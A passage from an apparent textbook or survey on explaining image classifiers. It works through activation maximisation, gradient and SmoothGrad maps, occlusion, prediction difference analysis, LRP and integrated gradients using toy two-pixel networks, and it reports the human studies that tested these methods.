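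Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to the question being measured, so their experiment lacks a useful control. It doesn't show how much worse a map made to answer "why husky?" would do on "why husky and not shih-tzu?" The bird experiment comes closer to testing that.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Two people who agree on the question can still get different attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices. The OR and AND networks can illustrate these choices on the white image (1,1).

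- The value function decides what the output counts as when some features are missing. Suppose only the first pixel is known. If a missing pixel counts as black, the AND network's output is 0. If the two pixels always match in the data and the method fills the gap accordingly, the output is 1.
- The reference, or baseline, decides what the input is compared with. Against a black image, integrated gradients gives each of the AND network's pixels 0.5. Against (1,0), it gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed.
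- The path decides how the input changes on the way from the baseline. A straight path from black to white gives the AND network's pixels 0.5 each. Whitening the first pixel and then the second gives 0 and 1, because the output doesn't move until the second step. The total is 1 either way.
- The perturbation distribution decides which altered inputs count, and how heavily. When all four black-and-white images counted equally, the linear fit to the OR network gave each pixel a coefficient of 0.5. Without the black image, the other three outputs are all 1, so both coefficients become 0.
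- The conservation rule decides what quantity passes back through the layers without loss. In LRP it is the class score, and in DeepLIFT it is the difference between the score and its value at the baseline.

A method needs only some of these choices. For example, integrated gradients depends on a baseline and a path, while LRP depends on a conservation rule. Two maps based on different choices can disagree even if both are calculated correctly, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the network.

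The list omits the output being explained and the layer that Grad-CAM uses, although the choice of layer can change the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also leaves out partial dependence and rule extraction, because they describe a whole model. Readers can place those methods too by using the four steps at the start of this section.

### Eight methods in one table

The table gives each method in its usual form. Five of the eight assign numbers to parts of a photograph, and people often draw all five as similar-looking heat maps, but each supports a different statement.

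| Method | What it explains, and for which inputs | Compared with | Exact statement it supports | Natural output form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | A neuron or class score, for any image the search can reach | Nearby images | If the search has converged, no small change to this image raises the score, after any penalty. | An image |
| Gradient map | A class score, for one photograph | The same photograph with tiny changes | The score changes at this rate as this pixel changes and the others stay the same. | A signed number for each pixel and colour |
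| Occlusion | A class score, for one photograph | The photograph with one patch covered | Covering this patch with this colour lowers the score by this much. | A number for each patch position |
| Integrated gradients | A class score or probability, for one photograph | A baseline image | On the straight path from this baseline, this pixel accounts for this much of the change in output. | A signed number for each pixel and colour, with a known total |
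| Grad-CAM | A class score, for one photograph and one layer | Small changes in that layer's activations | At this location, the feature maps weighted by their average gradients add up to this, with negative totals set to 0. | A coarse grid of numbers, zero or above |
| LIME | A chosen output, for altered copies of one photograph | Copies with different regions removed | In the simple model fitted to these copies, with these weights, this region has this coefficient. | A signed number for each region |
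| Partial dependence | The model's output, averaged over a dataset | The same data with the feature set to other values | If every row had this value for the feature and kept its other values, the average output would be this. | A curve |
| Surrogate tree | The whole model, over a dataset | The model's own outputs | This tree gives the same output as the model on this share of these inputs. | A tree and its fidelity |

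## Images made by activation maximisation

Activation maximisation, the first method in the table, searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Many papers call this method feature visualization and the chosen part a unit. A unit can be a single neuron, a class score or a channel, which is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image.

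*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, which searches among all possible inputs for those that activate a unit most strongly. A simpler method is to search only the images in a dataset, but the researcher then has to decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common.

### The search

The basic procedure has five steps:

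1. Choose a unit and keep the network's parameters fixed.
2. Start from an image of random noise or a plain grey one.
3. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising much, or for a set number of steps.

If f(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and α is a small step size, the fourth step is

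x ← x + α · ∂f(x)/∂x

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the rule in this form. Training a network works similarly, but changes the parameters instead of the images.

With nothing to hold it back, the search can often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the image after every step, so that its overall size matched the average in the dataset. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* subtracts a penalty instead, and most later work has done something similar:

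maximise S(x) − λ · ‖x‖²

S(x) is the class score, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In that paper, a pixel value of zero represented the average of the training images, so the penalty pulled every pixel towards a dull middle tone. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour.

The search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting points. On handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, most of them led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers. With patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer led to the same pattern.

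### What the penalty adds

The OR and AND networks show how much of the result can come from the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1.

| Image | Penalty | OR score | OR score minus penalty | AND score | AND score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
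| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The best image for the AND network is (1,1), which is a fair guide because the network needs both pixels to be white. The best image for the OR network is (0.5, 0.5), two grey pixels. This image doesn't show that one white pixel alone would be enough.

The result (0.5, 0.5) comes from the penalty, not the network. The network gives a score of 1 to every image whose pixels add up to at least 1, and because the penalty squares pixel values, it is lower for two grey pixels than for one white pixel. Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting noise. For example, a search that begins at (0.6, 0.1) raises both pixels equally and stops at (0.75, 0.25). If the penalty is kept but the search is limited to black and white pixels, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for best, and someone who saw both would understand the network much better.

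On the AND network, the search can instead fail because of its starting point. If it starts from a dark image, with pixels that add up to less than 1, the score has a gradient of zero and only the penalty affects the search. The search then converges to a black image, which no small change can improve, but this image doesn't show what excites the unit. This is a good reason to try several starting points and to report the final image's activation.

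### Making the images look natural

In a large image classifier, an unconstrained search produces images that look like noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes fine, meaningless patterns that excite a unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. To get recognisable images, researchers add an image prior, meaning any preference or restriction that steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. The squared-length penalty is a crude prior. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several other priors to get clearer images, and Olah and colleagues sort later priors into three families.

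- Frequency penalties discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They reduce the noise but also weaken real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps.
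- Learned priors come from a second model trained on real images.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned prior. Their generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code y and leaves the drawing to the generator:

maximise f(G(y)) − λ · ‖y‖

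The results look almost like photographs, but the realism could come from the generator rather than the network under study. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then produced jumbled, miscoloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes and normal ones for the ordinary classes. This is good evidence that the generator does not impose its own layout, colours and sharpness, but weaker evidence about finer details.

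In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a neuron and how recognisable it is. A clear picture is therefore not a sign that the search worked well. Image quality also fell when the network under study had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator, so one network's images may look clearer than another's only because the generator suits that network better.

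Montavon and colleagues argue that the right strength for a prior depends on its purpose. Someone checking a model for faults should use a weak prior, because a strong one can produce a convincing image of a boat even if the model would also give a high boat score to an absurd image. Someone who already trusts the model and wants to see how it represents a boat needs a stronger prior, because the search may otherwise end at an image unlike any real one.

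### Recent versions

Much recent work looks beyond single neurons, which often respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to these features, using the squared-length penalty, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and random transformations.

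Other work changes the prior. MACO treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each wave and searches only over their positions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make images for the neurons that contributed to one prediction. *VITAL* (2025) matches its images to statistics of real images, and its two user studies found the results easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies activation maximisation to a model of brain responses to make images that drive chosen parts of the human visual cortex.

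Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that the search for a single best image is itself a mistake. They argue that existing methods tend to produce either images that look unnatural or images that do not really activate the unit. They propose drawing many images from a distribution that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a required average activation. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the unit's activation, the new probability is proportional to

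p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

A larger β gives more weight to images that produce a strong activation. Suppose the four black-and-white images are equally common and β is 3. For the OR network, each of the three images with a white pixel then has a probability of about 33%, and the black image has 2%. For the AND network, (1,1) has 87% and the other three have about 4% each. A handful of samples would usually make the difference between the two networks obvious.

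However, nobody has an exact formula for p(x) for photographs. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and report good results on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. But a diffusion model is also a learned prior, so users still need to check how much of each picture comes from that prior.

### One image among many

An image made this way shows that one input activates the unit strongly, provided the researcher has checked the activation. Very different inputs may activate it just as strongly. The image doesn't show how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, which usually activate it far less.

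Olah and colleagues generated an image for one unit that showed eyes and downward curves, as though the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can itself add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

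### Can people use the images?

Three experiments have tested whether activation maximisation helps people predict how a unit will respond, whereas studies of how people read heat maps mostly concern a network's single predictions.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied channels in Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. They had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Some references were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method, and others were photographs.

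In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and they did little better without references. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating reference, accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

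The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images, and the comparison seems fair for that purpose. A more serious limitation is that the test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

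The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate causes from things that only occur with them. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

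Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time. The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so careless participants don't explain the result. However, the patches were all the same size, and a large square can't always separate an eye from the face around it, so the test may have been too coarse to reveal the advantage that supporters of synthetic images expect.

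Both experiments used a single, fairly old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-choosing task with 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. The larger models were no easier to read, even though they have more units and can give each one a narrower job. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all the models, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model tested with both.

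Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still very strong. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the explanations were synthetic images, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. The images seem to help people recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, but not understand much about what it does the rest of the time. The study didn't cover the largest vision model of its day, whose parameters were not public, so its results may not hold for much larger models.

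### What a maximum leaves open

Better priors might make the images more useful, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that no prior can make the images a reliable guide to an unknown network. They consider a user who knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and who must predict the unit's activation for some other input.

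The two-pixel networks show why this is impossible. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1,1) and their minimum of 0 at (0,0), so a user could receive the same information about each. But for (1,0), the OR network outputs 1 and the AND network outputs 0. The safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both networks, and any other guess has a larger error for one of them. The user can't tell whether the true value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

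Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way to minimise error on a dataset. Knowing that the output never falls as a pixel gets brighter, or that the function consists of flat or sloping linear pieces, does not help, because both are true of the OR and AND networks. The user can predict the output exactly only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. If they know that the output can change only slowly, they can still tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

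These results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible network. The images may still be useful on average for the networks people train, and the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that they can be informative. But a user can't tell from the image alone whether their network is one for which it is informative.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared how Inception V1 processes synthetic images and photographs. They used synthetic images that maximise class scores, because it is clear which class each score should respond to. In every layer, they measured the similarity between two images' activations on a scale where 1 was the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 the average for photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic image for a class scored close to 0 compared with photographs of that class. In these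 layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat can have odd colours and textures but still have the right shape. But the mismatch extends into the middle layers, where it is harder to excuse because those layers, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects. The test covered only one network and one way of making the images, but researchers can run it on any new method.

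People who control a network can also alter it so that these images become misleading while its behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes.

### A source of hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, who support the method, wrote in 2017 that feature visualization "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and presented it as one tool to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical of the method, recommend using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also advise looking at examples from the dataset.

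This is a reasonable defence, because a search can reveal something nobody would have thought to look for in a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues used their generator to make videos for a network that recognises human activities. The frames did not follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network did not use their order. The researchers then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed.

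## Sensitivity analysis and occlusion

Shuffling a video's frames and running the network again is a direct way to test whether their order affects the output. Researchers do much the same with photographs, changing the image very slightly or covering part of it and recording the effect on the class score.

### Gradient maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* treats the network as a linear classifier that holds only near the photograph in question:

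S(x) ≈ w · x + b

Here S is the class score, x is the image, b is a constant and w lists the derivatives of the score at that photograph, one for each colour in each pixel. A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, and the paper keeps the largest absolute value. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.3 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its pixel score is 0.5. Montavon and colleagues square the derivatives instead, which gives 0.35 if the three squares are added. In both versions, the viewer can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score.

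A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered slightly. It doesn't show which pixels produced the score, because the score can depend heavily on a pixel and still barely respond to a slight change in it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

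The bright pixels often lie on the object, which makes the misreading easy. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used gradient maps, together with a method that groups pixels by colour, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of images, against 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained without any information about where objects were, but it shows only that sensitive pixels tend to be near the object.

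The gradient is exactly what a user needs for some purposes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of making adversarial images, where an attacker wants the smallest change that will alter the output.

### Why the maps look scattered

Gradient maps usually look like a cloud of specks, and it was unclear at first whether the specks reflected the network or the method. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for people to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal.

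The OR network has one such jump. Both derivatives are 1 at (0.5, 0.45), where the pixels add up to 0.95, but drop to 0 at (0.55, 0.5), where the pixels add up to 1.05. A large network contains many ReLUs, each of which can cause a jump.

Depth seems to make the problem worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in ordinary deep networks look more like white noise as layers are added. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers. The analysis covers networks before training, so it doesn't show what happens in a trained classifier.

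Some of the pattern comes from the way networks shrink an image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so in the backward pass the whole gradient goes to one position in the block. Networks can also shrink an image by moving a filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 in this way to a uniform image. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every four and −1 for the fourth, so it forms a regular grid even though the image has no features.

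In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the fine detail in a ResNet50's gradients largely to max-pooling. The same detail appeared in an untrained copy of the network, and it weakened when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. They also removed the fine detail from the gradient and found that what remained predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient. The fine detail is a correct part of the derivative, since pooling is part of the network, but much of it has little to do with anything the network learned.

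### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x at x + noise

They recommend about 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation is 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20%.

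With 20% noise, SmoothGrad turns the OR network's jump into a gentle slope. Each pixel's average score is 0.57 at (0.5, 0.45) and 0.43 at (0.55, 0.5), instead of 1 and 0. If the derivatives keep their signs, this average approximates the gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of the image. A SmoothGrad map therefore reflects a blurred version of the network, and the noise level sets the amount of blur.

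The evidence that this is an improvement is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, but they had no ground truth for comparison. They also acknowledge that the sharpening might have some other cause. The noise can also cause a problem by pushing some pixels outside the valid range. In a white pixel, for example, half of the noisy values are brighter than white. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these out-of-range values account for up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps.

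### Altered backward rules

Two other methods get cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used deconvolution, which works back to the pixels layer by layer. At each layer, it puts values back where max-pooling had found the largest ones, sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* showed that deconvolution is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs.

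In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the ReLU rules of the gradient and deconvolution in guided backpropagation. The gradient blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores that input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal if either condition holds.

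| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, both altered rules discard a real effect. In the third, deconvolution passes a signal through a neuron that was switched off and so had no effect on the score. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither method computes a true gradient, so their values are not rates of change. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation makes a pixel stand out only if some path connects it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive.

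This can go badly wrong when two negatives make a positive. The OR network subtracts its hidden neuron from 1, so the signal reaching that neuron is always −1, and both altered rules discard it. They give (0, 0) for every image, even a dark one such as (0.2, 0.2), where brightening either pixel raises the output. Now suppose somebody builds the same function differently:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

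For pixel values between 0 and 1, this network gives the same output as the OR network. At (1, 1) its gradient is also (0, 0), but deconvolution and guided backpropagation now give (1, 1), because they keep the first term and drop the second. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore get opposite maps.

Guided backpropagation remains popular because its maps are sharp. Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, though it tended to fail on images with a uniform background. But sharpness is weak evidence that a map explains the model, and *Saliency Maps* reports that guided backpropagation failed a test of whether its maps depend on the model.

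### Covering part of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. The score for a position is the drop it causes:

occlusion score = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

They recorded the probability of the correct class, though the class score works equally well. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to some lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so a strongly activated feature does not necessarily matter to the classification.

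Occlusion scores are easier to interpret than derivatives because each one is the result of an experiment that anybody can repeat. Ancona and colleagues show that if the fill is black and the patch is a single pixel, the occlusion score equals the pixel's value multiplied by its average derivative as it brightens from black to that value. For the four-pixel cat classifier, this product is the pixel's term in the sum.

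The user has to choose the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one photograph, and only the larger patches produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. Small patches also take longer, since covering each pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately requires 50,176 runs of the network.

The fill is just as arbitrary, and Bau asks why the patch should be a grey square rather than a circle or a blur. On the AND network at (1, 0), covering the black pixel with black changes nothing, while covering it with white raises the output from 0 to 1. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) blurs the area around each pixel, which avoids hard edges and roughly preserves the colours. But a patch of plain blue sky looks the same after blurring, so it would score about zero even if the network relied on its colour.

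A more serious difficulty is that the covered photograph is unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts such unnatural inputs among the main ways attribution fails. When the score drops, the cause may be the missing face or the grey shape in its place. Zeiler and Fergus's maps give some evidence that the shape isn't the cause, because the same square had little effect in most other positions. But the network may still respond to a square in the middle of a face as if it were some new object, and the map can't rule that out.

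### Filling the gap with plausible pixels

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, try to make the covered image more natural. Their method, prediction difference analysis, replaces the patch with values that might plausibly have been there:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the 14 by 14 square around it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the patch from a statistical model of how pixels depend on their neighbours.
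3. Run the network on each version and average the probability of the class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability.
5. Repeat for every position, and give each pixel the average over all the patches that contained it.

The comparison uses odds, which are the probability of the class divided by the probability of everything else:

weight of evidence = log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(patch replaced)

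If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 2. A negative weight means the patch counted against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the prediction, while parts of its body counted against it, probably because the network treated them as evidence of a white wolf.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared these replacements with patches copied from the same position in other photographs. The drawn replacements gave maps that concentrated more on the object. With these, however, a pixel scores highly only if it is both important to the network and hard to predict from its neighbours, so the map would hardly show a predictable pixel even if the network relied on it. The replacements are also only roughly natural, because they come from a simple model (a multivariate normal distribution).

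The results depend on patch size. Removing single pixels had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers, but the signs of these effects were hard to interpret. Very large patches gave blurred maps. The method is also slow, taking 20 minutes per image on AlexNet, 30 on GoogLeNet and 70 on VGG.

### The saturation problem

All these methods share a weakness that appears with the white image (1, 1). The OR network's gradient there is (0, 0), because the output has already stopped rising. Turning one pixel black doesn't change the output either, so single-pixel occlusion also gives (0, 0). Both heat maps are blank, although the white pixels caused the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation.

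For prediction difference analysis, the table uses the change in the output itself, because the two networks don't return probabilities.

| Method at (1,1) | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | about (0, 0) | about (1, 1) |
| Deconvolution | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion, one pixel turned black | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
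| Prediction difference, pixels independent and equally often black or white | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Prediction difference, pixels always match | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, both pixels turned black | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

SmoothGrad doesn't help because the noise is too small. For it to help, the two pixels would have to lose more than half their total brightness, and there is about a 99% chance that this happens in none of the 50 copies. In the row where the pixels always match, the AND network also gets a blank map, because the method replaces each white pixel with another white one.

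Only covering both pixels at once reveals that the OR network used them. In a photograph, a larger patch can cover neighbouring pixels together, but other evidence for the same class may be far away. If a picture contains two dogs, covering one may leave the score for "dog" almost unchanged. Covering pairs of patches would solve this, but 100 patches make 4,950 pairs, and a picture of three dogs would require triples. Some methods, such as RISE, cover random sets of regions instead, but they typically need thousands of runs, according to Muzellec and colleagues.

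Scores for single pixels also don't add up to the effect of a group. The OR network's occlusion scores add up to 0 and the AND network's to 2, yet turning both pixels black lowers either output by 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that neither single-pixel occlusion nor any of the four gradient-based methods they study can give the right total for every group of pixels unless the network behaves linearly. When they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but the ranking from integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels.

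### Sensitivity analysis in statistics

Montavon and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" for squared gradients, and Zeiler and Fergus use it for occlusion. In statistics, global sensitivity analysis is something else. It takes a whole distribution of inputs, measures how widely the output varies, and divides that variance among the inputs. The share that belongs to input i alone is

Var(average output given xᵢ) / Var(output)

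Suppose each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. The OR network's output has a variance of 3/16. The output averages 1 when the first pixel is white and 0.5 when it is black, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The first pixel therefore accounts for a third of the variance, as does the second, and their interaction accounts for the rest. The shares are the same for the AND network.

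These shares describe the network over many images, not at (1,1) in particular. They also depend on the distribution of the images. If nine pixels in ten are white, each pixel alone accounts for about 9% of the variance in the OR network and 47% in the AND network. A taxonomy that lists "sensitivity analysis" as one method may therefore group a map of a single photograph with a summary of a whole dataset.

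## Dividing a class score among the pixels

Attribution methods divide a single photograph's class score among its pixels, rather than dividing the variance over many images. They give each pixel a signed number for its contribution to the score, which can differ greatly from the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed.

In the four-pixel cat classifier, the pixels' terms add up to −97.9, which is the cat score of −96.8 minus the 1.1 that a black image would get. The division is obvious because a linear classifier is a sum of such terms. A network with ReLUs has no such list of terms, so each method constructs one in its own way.

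### Gradient times input

The simplest method treats the network as if it were linear:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a linear classifier, this gives the terms of the sum. At the white image (1, 1), it gives (0, 0) for the OR network and (1, 1) for the AND network. Both networks output 1, but the numbers add up to 0 for the OR network and 2 for the AND network.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

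Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. The basic rule, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives it, is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what input i contributes to that neuron. Suppose two inputs have the values 2 and 1. Hidden neuron A adds them and gets 3, while hidden neuron B subtracts the second from the first and gets 1. If the class score is 2A + B = 7, A receives a relevance of 6 and B receives 1.

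| Neuron | Relevance | Contributions of the two inputs | Passed to first input | Passed to second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 and 1 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 × 2/1 = 2 | 1 × −1/1 = −1 |
| Total | 7 | | 6 | 1 |

The total is still 7. When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero and the relevances become huge. A common variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator.

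Gradient times input also gives (6, 1) here. Ancona and colleagues show that the two methods agree on any ReLU network without biases, if LRP uses the same rule with a negligible constant in every layer. With biases they can differ. At (1,1), LRP gives the AND network's pixels 0.5 each, because they contributed equally. The OR network's hidden neuron is 0 at (1,1), so its output of 1 comes entirely from a bias and the pixels get (0, 0). But in the other OR network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the two hidden neurons get relevances of 2 and −1. LRP splits each relevance equally between the pixels, so each pixel gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

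### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoids this dependence on construction, because it uses only gradients, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. It adds them up along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the photograph x:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum:

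1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Make m images at equal steps along the line from the baseline to the photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each one.
4. Average the gradients for each pixel, and multiply the average by the pixel's change from the baseline.
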